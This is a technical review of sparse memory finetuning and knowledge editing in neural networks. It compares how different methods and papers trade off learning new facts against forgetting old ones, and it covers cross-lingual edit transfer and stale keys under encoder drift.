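
| Entry | Lookups in this batch | Background batches | Score |
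|---|---|---|---|
| widely used | 400 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.004 × ln(1001/901) = 0.00042 |
| specialised | 100 | 4 of 1,000 | 0.001 × ln(1001/5) = 0.0053 |

The specialised entry scores about 12.6 times higher, even though the new batch retrieved it only a quarter as often. An entry that appeared in all 1,000 background batches would score zero no matter how often the new batch used it.

Training then changes only the values of the $t$ highest-scoring entries. The other retrieved entries still contribute to the model's output. The method ranks the entries again for each batch, so it needs no information about where one topic ends and another begins.

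### Learning 1,000 facts and 1,824 passages

For the TriviaQA test, Lin and colleagues rewrote 1,000 questions as statements and made enough paraphrases of each to fill a batch of 64. The model trained on one fact at a time, changing at most 500 entries per batch. The researchers then tested it with questions, so it had to use each fact in a form it had not trained on.

Sparse memory finetuning reached an F1 score above 0.7 on the new facts, about as good as training all the weights. Its F1 on NaturalQuestions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for training all the weights.

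These percentages describe falls from a low starting point. The dense model scored only 0.14 on NaturalQuestions when the researchers trained it so gently that it barely changed, so an 89% fall is a loss of about 0.12 and an 11% fall is a loss of about 0.015. The difference between the methods is still large, but the model could answer few of the questions even before the fall. The same barely trained model also scored 0.36 on the supposedly new facts, so it already knew a good part of them.

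The methods also started from different models. LoRA and full training used an ordinary dense model, while sparse memory finetuning used one with a memory layer, which did better on the held-out tests from the start. But the memory layer alone does not explain the result. When the researchers trained all the weights of the memory model, it forgot badly too. Its loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose to 3.87, compared with 1.5 for the barely trained dense model.

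The optimiser accounts for part of sparse memory finetuning's advantage. Lin and colleagues used AdamW for the dense model and plain gradient descent for the memory. Sparse memory finetuning caused less forgetting than the alternatives even when all used AdamW, and switching to plain gradient descent reduced its forgetting further. The switch helped the dense model less. With plain gradient descent, its best full-training run scored 0.65 on the new facts, but its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.01.

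The document test used 1,824 passages from the Wikipedia pages behind 100 SimpleQA questions. Another model generated varied study material from each passage, and each batch covered a single passage. The researchers raised $t$ to 10,000 because these batches held more information. At their best settings, all three methods produced about equally good answers to the questions, but LoRA and full training again caused more forgetting.

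If each passage in this test took one training step, the model made 18 million selections from a million entries, or 17 per entry on average. Many entries must therefore have changed repeatedly as new passages came in.

Most prompts will also reach at least one changed entry. A 100-token prompt makes 12,800 lookups, so if training had changed just 1% of the memory and lookups were spread evenly, about 128 would retrieve a changed value. Attention can then carry the effect from one token to later ones. In the four-entry codebook, an input that reaches no edited entry is guaranteed to keep its old output, but few whole prompts meet that condition here. TF-IDF reduces the damage by choosing entries that ordinary text rarely retrieves, but it can't rule damage out.

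### Why sparse lookup is not enough

The ranking matters because the model still forgot when Lin and colleagues trained every entry that a batch retrieved. Some of those entries are used for many kinds of text, so training them on a fact about a swimmer also changes the output for a recipe. With $t$ = 500 and the TF-IDF ranking, the model learned about as much and forgot less.

The four-entry example from the start shows how freezing an entry helps. Under the top-two rule, A and B both retrieved entries 1 and 2, and a gradient step on A moved the output for B 82% as far as the output for A. If we freeze entry 2, which matters most for B, and train only entry 1, the figure falls to 57%. It would fall to zero if we trained only entries that B does not retrieve.

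Ranking entries by raw counts, without the background correction, did worse. With 500 trainable entries, the model learned the facts about as well as with TF-IDF but forgot more. The gap widened with only 50 trainable entries, presumably because many of those 50 were entries that every text retrieves.

Forgetting also depends on the background text. When Lin and colleagues used the TriviaQA questions themselves as the background, the model forgot significantly more because the ranking no longer identified entries that other subjects needed. NaturalQuestions worked about as well as web text.

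The choice of background data therefore determines which skills the method protects. An entry that the model needs for Icelandic might not appear in any of 1,000 batches of mostly English text. If a new fact retrieved that entry, TF-IDF would rank it among the best entries to update. AlphaEdit has the same weakness, because it protects only the knowledge represented in its sample.

### How many entries hold one fact

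To learn how the memory stores a fact, Lin and colleagues looked for the entries that every paraphrase of it retrieved and that the question retrieved too. They call these the core set, and typically found 100 to 500 entries per fact. These are three of their examples:

| Fact | Core set | Trainable entries needed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| how long a swimmer was banned over a drugs test | 477 | 25 |
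| the name of the cat in a television comedy | 169 | 25 |
| the first US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

Training on paraphrases of a fact helps the model answer a question about it only if the training changes some memory entries that the question also retrieves. TF-IDF is used to select these entries without access to the question. The selected entries tended to be retrieved at the same points in the sentence as the core set, the entries that the paraphrases and the question share. These points were often the ends of names.

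A core set can include entries that are not specific to one fact. A 20-token question retrieves at most 2,560 entries, so a core set of 477 would be nearly a fifth of them. Some of the 477 probably respond to common phrasing or to sport in general, and the small numbers in the last column suggest that the model did not need most of them.

ROME's edits damage other facts about the same subject, and the link with names means that memory layers may have the same problem. If the trained entries respond to the swimmer's name, a question about her medals may retrieve them too. The held-out tests covered general trivia, common sense and mathematics, so they provide little evidence about whether other facts about the same person survive. A direct test would teach the model one fact about a person and then ask about the others.

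### Adding a memory to a finished model

Most trained language models have no memory layer, so using this method means adding one. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added a separate memory of 16,384 entries at each of three layers of Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with about 494 million weights. One design replaced the feed-forward layer with the memory, and another kept that layer and added the memory's output to the layer's output.

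The new memories were untrained, so the researchers first trained them on 50,000 replies from an assistant dataset. They then froze everything except the values and taught the model MedMCQA, a medical exam with four choices per question. Each training step changed 512 entries per memory.

They compared TF-IDF with a ranking based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Let $p(i)$ be entry $i$'s share of the lookups in the batch, and $p_0(i)$ its share of all the lookups in the background text. Leaving out the small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is

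$$p(i)\,\log\frac{p(i)}{p_0(i)}$$

TF-IDF measures background use only by how many batches used an entry, whereas the KL rule also accounts for how often they used it. This can reverse the order of the two entries in the earlier example. Suppose the widely used entry appeared in 900 background batches but only a few times in each, so that it received 0.01% of background lookups, while the specialised entry received 0.00001%. The widely used entry then scores 0.004 × ln(40) = 0.015 and the specialised one scores 0.001 × ln(10,000) = 0.009, so the KL rule would train the widely used entry first.

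The table shows results on 1,000 test questions from each exam, averaged over several runs. "Adjustable" means that training could also change how strongly the added memory affected the model. Lower perplexity on Wikipedia text is better.

| Method | MedMCQA | TriviaQA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Memory replaces layers, KL | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| Memory replaces layers, TF-IDF | 35.5% | 20.7% | 16.5 |
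| Memory added, KL | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Memory added, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 25.5% | 12.8 |
| Memory added, adjustable, KL | 37.8% | 22.3% | 13.1 |
| Memory added, adjustable, TF-IDF | 36.9% | 24.5% | 13.5 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full training | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

With the KL rule, the added memory gained 2.5 points on the medical exam and lost almost nothing elsewhere. LoRA gained 4.6 points and full training gained 5.4, but both caused much larger losses elsewhere. With the original TF-IDF rule, the same design gained only 0.2 points. The design reached 2.5 points only when the memory's strength was adjustable.

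Gupta and colleagues list one setting for LoRA and one for full training, so their comparison does not show that sparse updates forget less for the same amount of learning. A method that learns less will often forget less too, and LoRA with a lower learning rate might also have gained 2.5 points with little damage. Lin and colleagues tested each method at many settings, and sparse memory finetuning still had the best combinations of learning and forgetting.

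The updates were also less sparse than those of Lin and colleagues. Each step changed 512 of the 16,384 entries in each memory, or 3.1%, compared with 0.05% in the TriviaQA test. The medical training took about 11,250 steps, enough to select each entry about 350 times on average. A larger memory might have learned more or forgotten less.

Replacing the feed-forward layers clearly damaged the model, raising perplexity by about 26%. At least part of this damage probably came from discarding trained layers, which happened before the model had learned any medicine. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of local updates from the effect of the preparatory training.

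*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, used the replacement design and reported fast learning with little forgetting. TF-IDF preserved old knowledge better when the model learned from TriviaQA, and a KL rule did better with SimpleQA. Unlike the later KL rule, this one counted background batches rather than individual lookups.

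The paper describes its set-up inconsistently. It gives the preparatory training as 20,000 samples in one place and 10,000 in another. It names the target task first as HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and later as TriviaQA. It also labels the results "recovery", its name for the preparatory stage. It has no LoRA comparison and shows its scores only as curves. Given these problems and the later finding that replacement does harm, the table above is the better evidence on retrofitted memories.

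### A larger model with fixed addresses

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, tested a related kind of memory on a far larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model has 125 billion weights plus a table of 320 million rows, which its developers trained together. The table uses a fixed formula instead of learned keys. The formula turns each pair and triple of neighbouring tokens into row numbers, and every token retrieves 16 rows. Training therefore can't change which rows an input reaches, though unrelated phrases sometimes share a row.

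Wu taught the model to form inflected words in seven languages, one after another, using 5,000 examples per language. In one version, Wu trained only the table rows that the model retrieved for the examples. In a second, Wu trained the same LoRA on each language in turn. In a third, Wu trained a new LoRA for each language and merged it into the weights.

| Measure | Table rows | Single LoRA | New LoRA each time |
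|---|---|---|---|
| Change in loss on code | −0.002 | +0.080 | +0.025 |
| Code problems lost / gained, of 64 | 0 / 4 | 7 / 8 | 6 / 10 |
| Maths problems lost / gained, of 128 | 10 / 7 | 47 / 8 | 1 / 24 |
| Final accuracy over the seven languages | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Average rise in loss on earlier languages | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.157 |

Training the table barely changed the model's general skills. The two LoRA versions' maths results are hard to interpret because much of the change came from whether the model finished its answers in a readable format. The code loss gives a cleaner comparison, and it also favours the table.

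The table learned the difficult languages poorly. On Navajo it got 6 of 64 test words right just after training, while both LoRA versions got 23. It had fewer trainable parameters, 8 to 24 million per language against 2.8 billion for LoRA, so it may have learned poorly because it had few rows as well as because of the type of memory. Wu ran the experiment once, with the languages in one order.

Unlike Lin and colleagues, Wu trained every retrieved row without ranking them, yet the general skills survived. The fixed addresses may explain why. Fragments of Navajo words rarely occur in English mathematics or in code, so Navajo text retrieves few of the rows that those inputs use. With learned keys, different words can retrieve the same entry because they share a grammatical role or a broad topic.

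### Protecting facts the memory learned earlier

The loss on earlier languages rose as much with the table as with a single LoRA. Training on each new language updated at least 51,000 rows, of which only 1,277 to 4,911 were shared with earlier languages. But the shared rows included those that every prompt retrieved for the fixed wording around the question, and training on each language rewrote them. Wu found a similar pattern after adding an empty table to Llama-3-8B, which has none of its own.

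Wu suggests leaving the shared rows fixed. The TF-IDF ranking does this for entries that are common in its background text, but fixed prompt wording may rarely appear on ordinary web pages. The entries that wording activates would then rank as specialised and be trained for each new task. Lin and colleagues never update their background counts, so the score does not protect entries that stored the previous hundred facts.

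*A Parametric Memory Head for Continual Generative Retrieval* (Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke, 2026) uses lookup counts that grow over time. Its model, a version of T5, finds documents by writing out their identifiers. The model started with half of a document collection, and the rest arrived in five equal batches. After each batch, the system added the new queries' lookups to a running total for each memory entry. It never trained the 10% of entries with the highest totals, and it ranked the others by a score similar to TF-IDF, changing 10,000 values each time.

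Forgetting was measured as the average drop in search score, on a scale from 0 to 100, for earlier documents. On the MS MARCO collection, the drop was 55.7 points after training all the model's weights on each new batch. Adding the memory step reduced it to 22.6 points. With LoRA in place of full training, the memory step reduced the drop from 48.7 to 19.8 points. Search scores on the newest documents fell only slightly.

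The memory step helped with old documents even though it trained only on queries about new ones, and it is not obvious why. Mekonnen and colleagues describe the step as recalibrating how the model scores each possible next piece of an identifier. It came after training had already changed the ordinary weights. That training caused most of the forgetting, since a model with frozen weights lost only about 3 points on its first documents when the collection doubled. The experiment shows that a memory can repair part of the damage, but not whether the memory could have learned the new documents by itself.

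## What happens to a local edit when the inputs change?

A sparse memory keeps an edit local by sending each input to only a few entries, so anything that changes which entries an input reaches can undo the edit or spread it to other inputs. The discrete key-value bottleneck tolerates small random changes to its inputs well. Asking a question in another language or retraining the network that produces the queries is more likely to disrupt an edit, though most of the evidence on both comes from dense networks.

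### Three kinds of change

| Change | What moves | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of data arrive in training | neither the keys nor the old queries | collisions |
| Known content appears in a new form | the queries for that content | misses, and some collisions |
| The encoder changes | the queries for every input | stale keys, which cause misses and collisions |

Suppose a classifier trained on animal pictures is then trained on X-rays. If the encoder and keys stay fixed, every animal picture still selects the same entries. But some X-rays may select those entries too, and training on them would then change the values used for animal pictures. The X-rays may also interfere with one another, because the keys were placed on animal pictures and probably only a few are near the X-rays.

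Suppose someone corrects the label of a car photographed by day, and the same car is later photographed at night. The encoder gives the night picture a different query, and if that query is nearest to another key, the correction doesn't apply. An unrelated picture's query could also move to the corrected entry, causing a collision.

Further training of the encoder moves the queries for all pictures, old and new, while the keys stay where they were. A key is stale when the inputs it was placed for no longer produce queries near it.

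In a bottleneck with many codebooks, a changed input often still receives part of an edit made for the original. By the $m/C$ rule, a shifted picture that keeps 200 of its original 256 keys receives 200/256 = 78% of the update. GRACE makes one lookup, so it applies the edit either fully or not at all.

### A theorem about shifted inputs

Träuble and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the bottleneck to be robust. Let $g(x)$ be the shifted form of an input $x$, with the same label $y$, and let $\ell$ be the error on one example, which never exceeds some maximum $M$. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns a bottleneck $f$ trained on $n$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

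$$E_{\text{shifted}} \le E_{\text{train}} + c\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2e}{\delta}} + B$$

The left side, $E_{\text{shifted}}$, is the average error on shifted inputs. The first term on the right, $E_{\text{train}}$, is the average error on the training examples. The second allows for the chance that those examples were unrepresentative, and for a given $c$ it shrinks as $n$ grows. The last is the effect of the shift:

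$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y,k} n_{k,y}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(g(x)),y)-\ell(f(x),y)\,\big|\,x \text{ reaches } k,\ \text{label } y\big]$$

Here $k$ is a combination of keys, one from each codebook, and $n_{k,y}$ is the number of training examples with that combination and label $y$. $B$ is the average rise in error that the shift causes across these groups, weighted by $n_{k,y}$.

The shift term is zero if every shifted input $g(x)$ reaches the same combination of keys as $x$, because the decoder then receives the same values and gives the same answer.

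For a network without a bottleneck, the theorem includes an additional term that grows with the network's capacity to fit random noise. The bottleneck avoids that term because it produces the same output for all inputs with the same keys.

This theorem covers known content in a new form. It does not show whether learning new classes makes the model forget old ones, because any forgetting would raise the training error, which the theorem takes as given.

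### How much the theorem supports

The theorem assumes the stability we want to establish. If shifted inputs do not keep their keys, $B$ is just the rise in error caused by the shift, and the theorem does not predict its size.

The condition is also stricter than it needs to be, because a picture has to keep all 256 keys. If each key had an independent 99% chance of staying the same, only $0.99^{256} \approx 8\%$ of pictures would keep them all. But the average picture would keep 99% of its keys, and its logits might hardly change, so the bottleneck could be much more robust than the theorem guarantees.

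The constant $c$ causes a more serious problem. The proof gives

$$c = M\sqrt{\zeta}\,\sum_{y,k}\sqrt{p_{k,y}}, \qquad \zeta = \max\big(1,\ \ln(\text{labels} \times \text{key combinations})\big)$$

where $p_{k,y}$ is the probability that an input has combination $k$ and label $y$. If inputs fall into $N$ equally likely groups, the sum is $N \times \sqrt{1/N} = \sqrt{N}$, so $c$ grows with the number of groups.

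With 256 codebooks of 4,096 entries, the number of possible combinations is

$$4{,}096^{256} = 2^{3{,}072} \approx 10^{925}$$

Most entries are used for only about 5 to 75 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Two pictures share a combination of entries only if they match in all 256 codebooks, so nearly every picture probably has a unique combination.

At 95% confidence ($\delta$ = 0.05), the second term of the bound is 0.21 times $M$ for a single codebook of 40 equally used keys, each reached by only one of the ten classes. That is small enough to be useful. With 50,000 groups, the term is 11 times $M$, even if we calculate $\zeta$ as though no other combinations existed. The error can never exceed $M$, so the bound places no useful limit on the error of the standard bottleneck.

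The comparison with ordinary networks is weak for a related reason. The proof divides an ordinary network's inputs into the same groups, even though that network has no keys, so the ordinary network's bound includes the same inflated $c$. A smaller upper bound on the bottleneck's error doesn't mean the error itself is smaller.

Even a tight bound on average error would be a poor way to judge whether an edit is local. If an edit changed the answers to one unrelated input in a thousand, the average error would rise by at most $M$/1,000. Locality depends on those few inputs, and the theorem does not limit the harm to any one of them.

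### Why small shifts may leave the keys unchanged

A small shift can leave the bottleneck's selected keys unchanged because each random matrix discards most directions in the encoder's output, and a query that does move keeps its key unless it crosses into another key's region.

Suppose the encoder outputs (3, 1) and there are two codebooks. One uses only the first number and has keys at 2 and 5, and the other uses only the second and has keys at 0 and 4. A shift then adds (0.2, 2), changing the output to (3.2, 3).

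| Codebook | Query before → after | Nearest key before → after |
|---|---|---|
| first number | 3 → 3.2 | 2 → 2 |
| second number | 1 → 3 | 0 → 4 |

The large part of the shift has no effect on the first codebook, and the small part is not enough to change its key. The second codebook's key changes. With many matrices, a picture is therefore likely to keep some of its keys.

A random matrix is very unlikely to remove a shift entirely. On average, it shrinks the shift and the differences between pictures by the same factor, so the shift stays as large relative to those differences. The benefit comes from variation between the codebooks, since some matrices happen to shrink a given shift much more than others.

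### The test with random noise

To test robustness, Träuble and colleagues added Gaussian noise to either a picture's pixels or the encoder's output. Accuracy hardly changed until the noise level exceeded about 0.1, then fell substantially. They report that a picture with that much noise in its pixels is almost unrecognisable to the eye.

The result shows that classification is stable, but an edit may be less stable. Noise can move a picture of a car from one key to another whose value also favours "car", and the model still classifies it correctly. If someone had corrected the label of that one picture, the same move could lose part of the correction. To measure this, we would need to know how many keys each picture kept after noise was added.

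Random noise is also milder than many real changes. A query crosses from one key's region into another's only if the encoder's output moves far enough towards the boundary between them. With ResNet50, noise of 0.1 on each of the 2,048 outputs has a total length of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{2{,}048}$ = 4.5, but it typically moves the output by only 0.1 in any given direction. A new camera or different lighting might move the output by the same total length in a consistent direction. If that direction were straight towards the boundary, the query would move 45 times as far towards it as it typically does with random noise.

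### Keys placed on other data

Keys can be placed using different data from the data the model later learns. Träuble and colleagues placed the keys for CIFAR-10 using three other image datasets, CIFAR-100, STL10 and ImageNet, which differ in resolution and in the scenes they show. Accuracy was only slightly lower than with keys placed using CIFAR-10 itself.

Two-dimensional maps of one codebook's keys and queries also show how well the keys cover the data, though only roughly, because such maps distort distances. Keys placed using CIFAR-100 covered that dataset broadly. They covered CIFAR-10 more thinly and bunched together in places, but every class had some keys nearby. With the ConvMixer encoder, keys placed using a low-resolution version of ImageNet also included at least a few near each class.

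Collisions become more likely when new data uses only a small fraction of the keys. When all the keys are in use, two pictures assigned to keys at random share a key in 0.06 codebooks on average. That figure would rise to 0.6 if the new data used only a tenth of the keys, and to 6 if it used only a hundredth. A large codebook would then behave like a small one for the new data, and small codebooks did worse when classes arrived in sequence.

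The same approach worked for text. When Diera and colleagues placed the keys using Wikipedia instead of the task data, the version with an averaging decoder lost 0.9 points on GLUE and 1.8 on product reviews. But Wikipedia covers a huge range of subjects, and the image datasets all show ordinary objects and animals, so neither test is as demanding as going from animals to X-rays.

### The same fact in another language

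Translation is a demanding test of a local edit, because all the words may change while the meaning stays the same. Ideally, editing a fact in English should also change the answer in Chinese.

In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) tested this with 1,010 invented changes to facts, many about Chinese history and literature. They wrote each one in Chinese first and then in English. The table shows reliability after MEMIT made 1,000 edits to Llama3-8B, or 2,000 when it edited in both languages.

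| Language of the edits | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| both | 63.2% | 72.7% |

MEMIT's edits probably hardly transferred between English and Chinese, although its English edits seem to carry over to Chinese fairly well. PMET, another editing method in the same comparison, scored 42% to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English, whichever language it edited. A model with no successful edits would probably score about the same, because the test gives credit for each correct token.

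Editing a fact in both Chinese and English worked almost as well in each language as editing it in that language alone. Hu and colleagues found that the Chinese and English edits changed the network in directions nearly at right angles to each other, and that editing in both languages produced almost exactly the sum of the two changes. The same fact could also have one new answer in Chinese and a different one in English.

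*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) examines why edits made in one language fail to transfer to others. Its clearest results come from using AlphaEdit to make English CounterFact edits to Llama-3.1-8B. After the edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but only 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

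They separate two causes. The first is how much of the edit reaches the translated prompt, which we can call $\alpha$. For ROME, $\alpha$ is the fraction from the formula for side effects, with the translated prompt as the other query.

The fraction of the edit that carried over, $\alpha$, peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 for German but stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu.

The second cause is the direction of the change. Let $r_1$ be the change in the layer's output that the English edit makes, and $r_2$ the change that an edit in the other language would make. We can split $r_2$ into a multiple of $r_1$, written $\gamma r_1$, and a part $r_\perp$ at right angles to it. The difference between the change needed and the change delivered is then

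$$\frac{\lVert r_2 - \alpha r_1 \rVert^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2} = (\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_\perp \rVert^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2}$$

Changing $\alpha$ affects only the first term. The English edit cannot supply $r_\perp$, which was about 0.9 times as long as $r_1$. Choosing the best of seven layers for each fact lowered this ratio only to 0.77 to 0.80.

The researchers then trained layers 16 to 25 so that translations of the same fact produced similar vectors. The table shows averages for ROME at layer 20 before and after this training.

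| Language | Share that arrives, $\alpha$ | Share needed, $\gamma$ | Length of $r_\perp$ relative to $r_1$ | New answer more probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.49 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 73% → 61% |
| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 50% → 50% |
| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 47% → 59% |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 34% → 40% |

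After the training, much more of the edit carried over, but $\alpha$ exceeded $\gamma$ in every language. In Hindi, for example, 0.62 of the English change carried over when only 0.26 was wanted. Putting these averages into the formula gives a larger total mismatch for Hindi than before. The training also cut accuracy on XNLI, a test of multilingual reasoning, by 4 to 8 points.

The success rates in the last column are hard to interpret because ROME scored only 51% in English before the training, less than in German. The internal measurements are better evidence here.

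### What carries over to sparse routing

These experiments changed dense layers, so they do not measure how often a codebook would fail to match a translated prompt. GRACE compares queries by distance and HoReN by direction, and neither uses ROME's matrix $C$. HoReN also averages vectors over much of the prompt. But the low values of $\alpha$ for Hindi and Urdu suggest that translated prompts can produce very different queries, in which case a codebook with a cut-off would not apply the edit at all.

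If the translated prompt matches the entry, the codebook passes on the whole value, so it cannot apply only 3% of the edit. The value could still be wrong, because it was trained to produce an answer in English and the later layers may need a different vector to produce the answer in Hindi. But many vectors may produce the same answer, so a difference in direction between the English and Hindi vectors does not prove that the English value would fail. A direct test would store an edit in English, ask the question in Hindi, and record separately whether the query matched and whether the answer was right.

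Storing a separate entry for each language should avoid both problems. The MEMIT results suggest that such edits would coexist, and in a codebook they would not even share weights. But someone would have to translate every edit, and the memory would grow with the number of languages.

### When the encoder itself changes

The same input can produce a different query if developers train the encoder further or fine-tune a language model with an attached codebook.

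Wu gives an exact way to separate the effects of such training on a dense layer. Let the rows of $K$ be the vectors entering the layer and let $W$ be its weights. The layer's output then changes by

$$K_{\text{new}}W_{\text{new}} - K_{\text{old}}W_{\text{old}} = K_{\text{old}}(W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}}) + (K_{\text{new}}-K_{\text{old}})W_{\text{new}}$$

The first part comes from changing the layer's own weights. The second comes from changes to the layer's input, and Wu calls it key drift because editing papers call that input a key. In a sparse memory, the input is the query, so the queries drift and the stored keys become stale. Training any earlier layer can cause this, even if the layer that holds the edit stays the same.

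In a dense layer, a small drift in the input causes a small change in the output, but the output of a nearest-key lookup changes in jumps. Suppose keys at 0 and 1 have values 10 and 50. A query that drifts from 0.3 to 0.45 still gets 10, but at 0.55 it gets 50.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured how well edits to ordinary weights survive later training. They made 1,000 ZsRE edits and then fine-tuned each model on unrelated common-sense questions. The table shows the success rate of the edits.

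| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama2-7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

The damage varied widely, and training all the layers sometimes did almost none. Cheng and colleagues also trained only the layers that the edits had not changed, which is a more relevant test for a codebook. More edits failed than when they trained all the layers, even though the edited weights stayed the same. Changes elsewhere in the network had evidently stopped the edits from working.

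*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that edits survive better when fine-tuning leaves the edited layer alone and trains layers far from it. The two papers therefore disagree about whether leaving the edited layer alone is enough, and distance from the edit may explain part of the difference. The second paper also found that edited facts survive less well than facts from the original training. It suggests this is because an edit sits in a few layers and often depends on one wording, while the original training presented each fact in many forms.

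Training the layers before a codebook can move queries away from their keys. Training the layers after it can change how they use the stored values, so an edit can fail even when the query still matches its key.

Language models with external memories have shown signs of the same problem. In *Memorizing Transformers* (2022), a model stored vectors from earlier parts of a long document while its weights were still changing, so the older vectors became stale. Scaling the keys and queries kept old and new ones comparable in length but did not remove the problem. Training from scratch with a large memory sometimes worked worse than starting with 8,192 entries and enlarging the memory later, and the paper suggests staleness as a possible reason.

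*Large Product Key Memory for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) suggests that drift in memory layers may reinforce itself. Entries that training rarely updates lag behind changes in the rest of the model, so queries match them less often and they receive even fewer updates. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to explain poor results, and predicts that the effect would be worse in fine-tuning.

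Drift can also arise within a network that has several memory layers. An edit in the first memory changes the vectors that reach the second, so the edited input may retrieve different entries there. An input that retrieves no edited entry in the first memory reaches the second unchanged, so the guarantee still holds for that input.

Fixed addresses, like those of the table Wu tested, avoid stale keys. But a translation contains different tokens and mostly reaches different rows, so the table can miss known content that appears in a new form.

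### Detecting and repairing stale keys

Träuble and colleagues suggest monitoring the distance from each query to its nearest key, since growing distances may mean that the inputs have shifted. This is only a proposal for the bottleneck, but GRACE and HoReN already apply a similar check to single inputs, ignoring queries that match no key closely enough.

The distance from a query to its nearest key can't reveal every shift. If the keys are at 0 and 10 and a query moves from 1 to 9, it is still 1 away from its nearest key, but that is now the wrong key. An operator could catch this by recording which entries some test inputs reach and checking later whether those inputs still reach the same entries.

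Träuble and colleagues also propose adding or moving keys when the inputs shift. When Diera and colleagues tested moving them, performance dropped sharply. After learning eight news topics, their bottleneck scored 29.8% with keys readjusted for each new topic, compared with about 82% with fixed keys. On GLUE, it scored 58.1% with readjusted keys and 69.7% with fixed ones. The loss was smaller on product reviews (81.0% against 83.9%), where the tasks were similar and used the same labels.

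The experiment used $\gamma$ = 0.2, so each batch replaced 80% of a key's running average. A key could therefore leave its old position within a few batches while keeping its old value. The experiment doesn't show what slower updates would do.

Adding keys leaves the old ones in place, but it can still change old predictions. A new key takes over part of the space around it, and old inputs in that part now get its value. If the new key copies the value of the nearest old key, inputs that used to reach that old key keep their outputs, but the new region may also include inputs that used to reach other keys, and their outputs could change. GRACE shows that adding keys can work for single corrections, where a radius limits each key's reach, but adding keys to the bottleneck remains untested.

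Retraining the encoder is the most ambitious remedy. Träuble and colleagues suggest occasionally training the encoder, the random matrices and the keys on unlabelled data, separately from the task. They did not test this, and they warn that fine-tuning an encoder can distort features it needs for unfamiliar inputs. The closest evidence is the language-alignment experiment by Verma and colleagues, which had mixed results and reduced accuracy on XNLI. Rizwan and colleagues had more success with a small extra network that rearranges the vectors used for matching and leaves the language model unchanged.

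It is safer to finish training the encoder before placing any keys. If the encoder has to change later, a codebook's operator can run the logged prompts through the new model to get new keys, then retrain the values. Repairing a bottleneck this way would require its old training pictures, and one reason for using a bottleneck was to avoid keeping old data.
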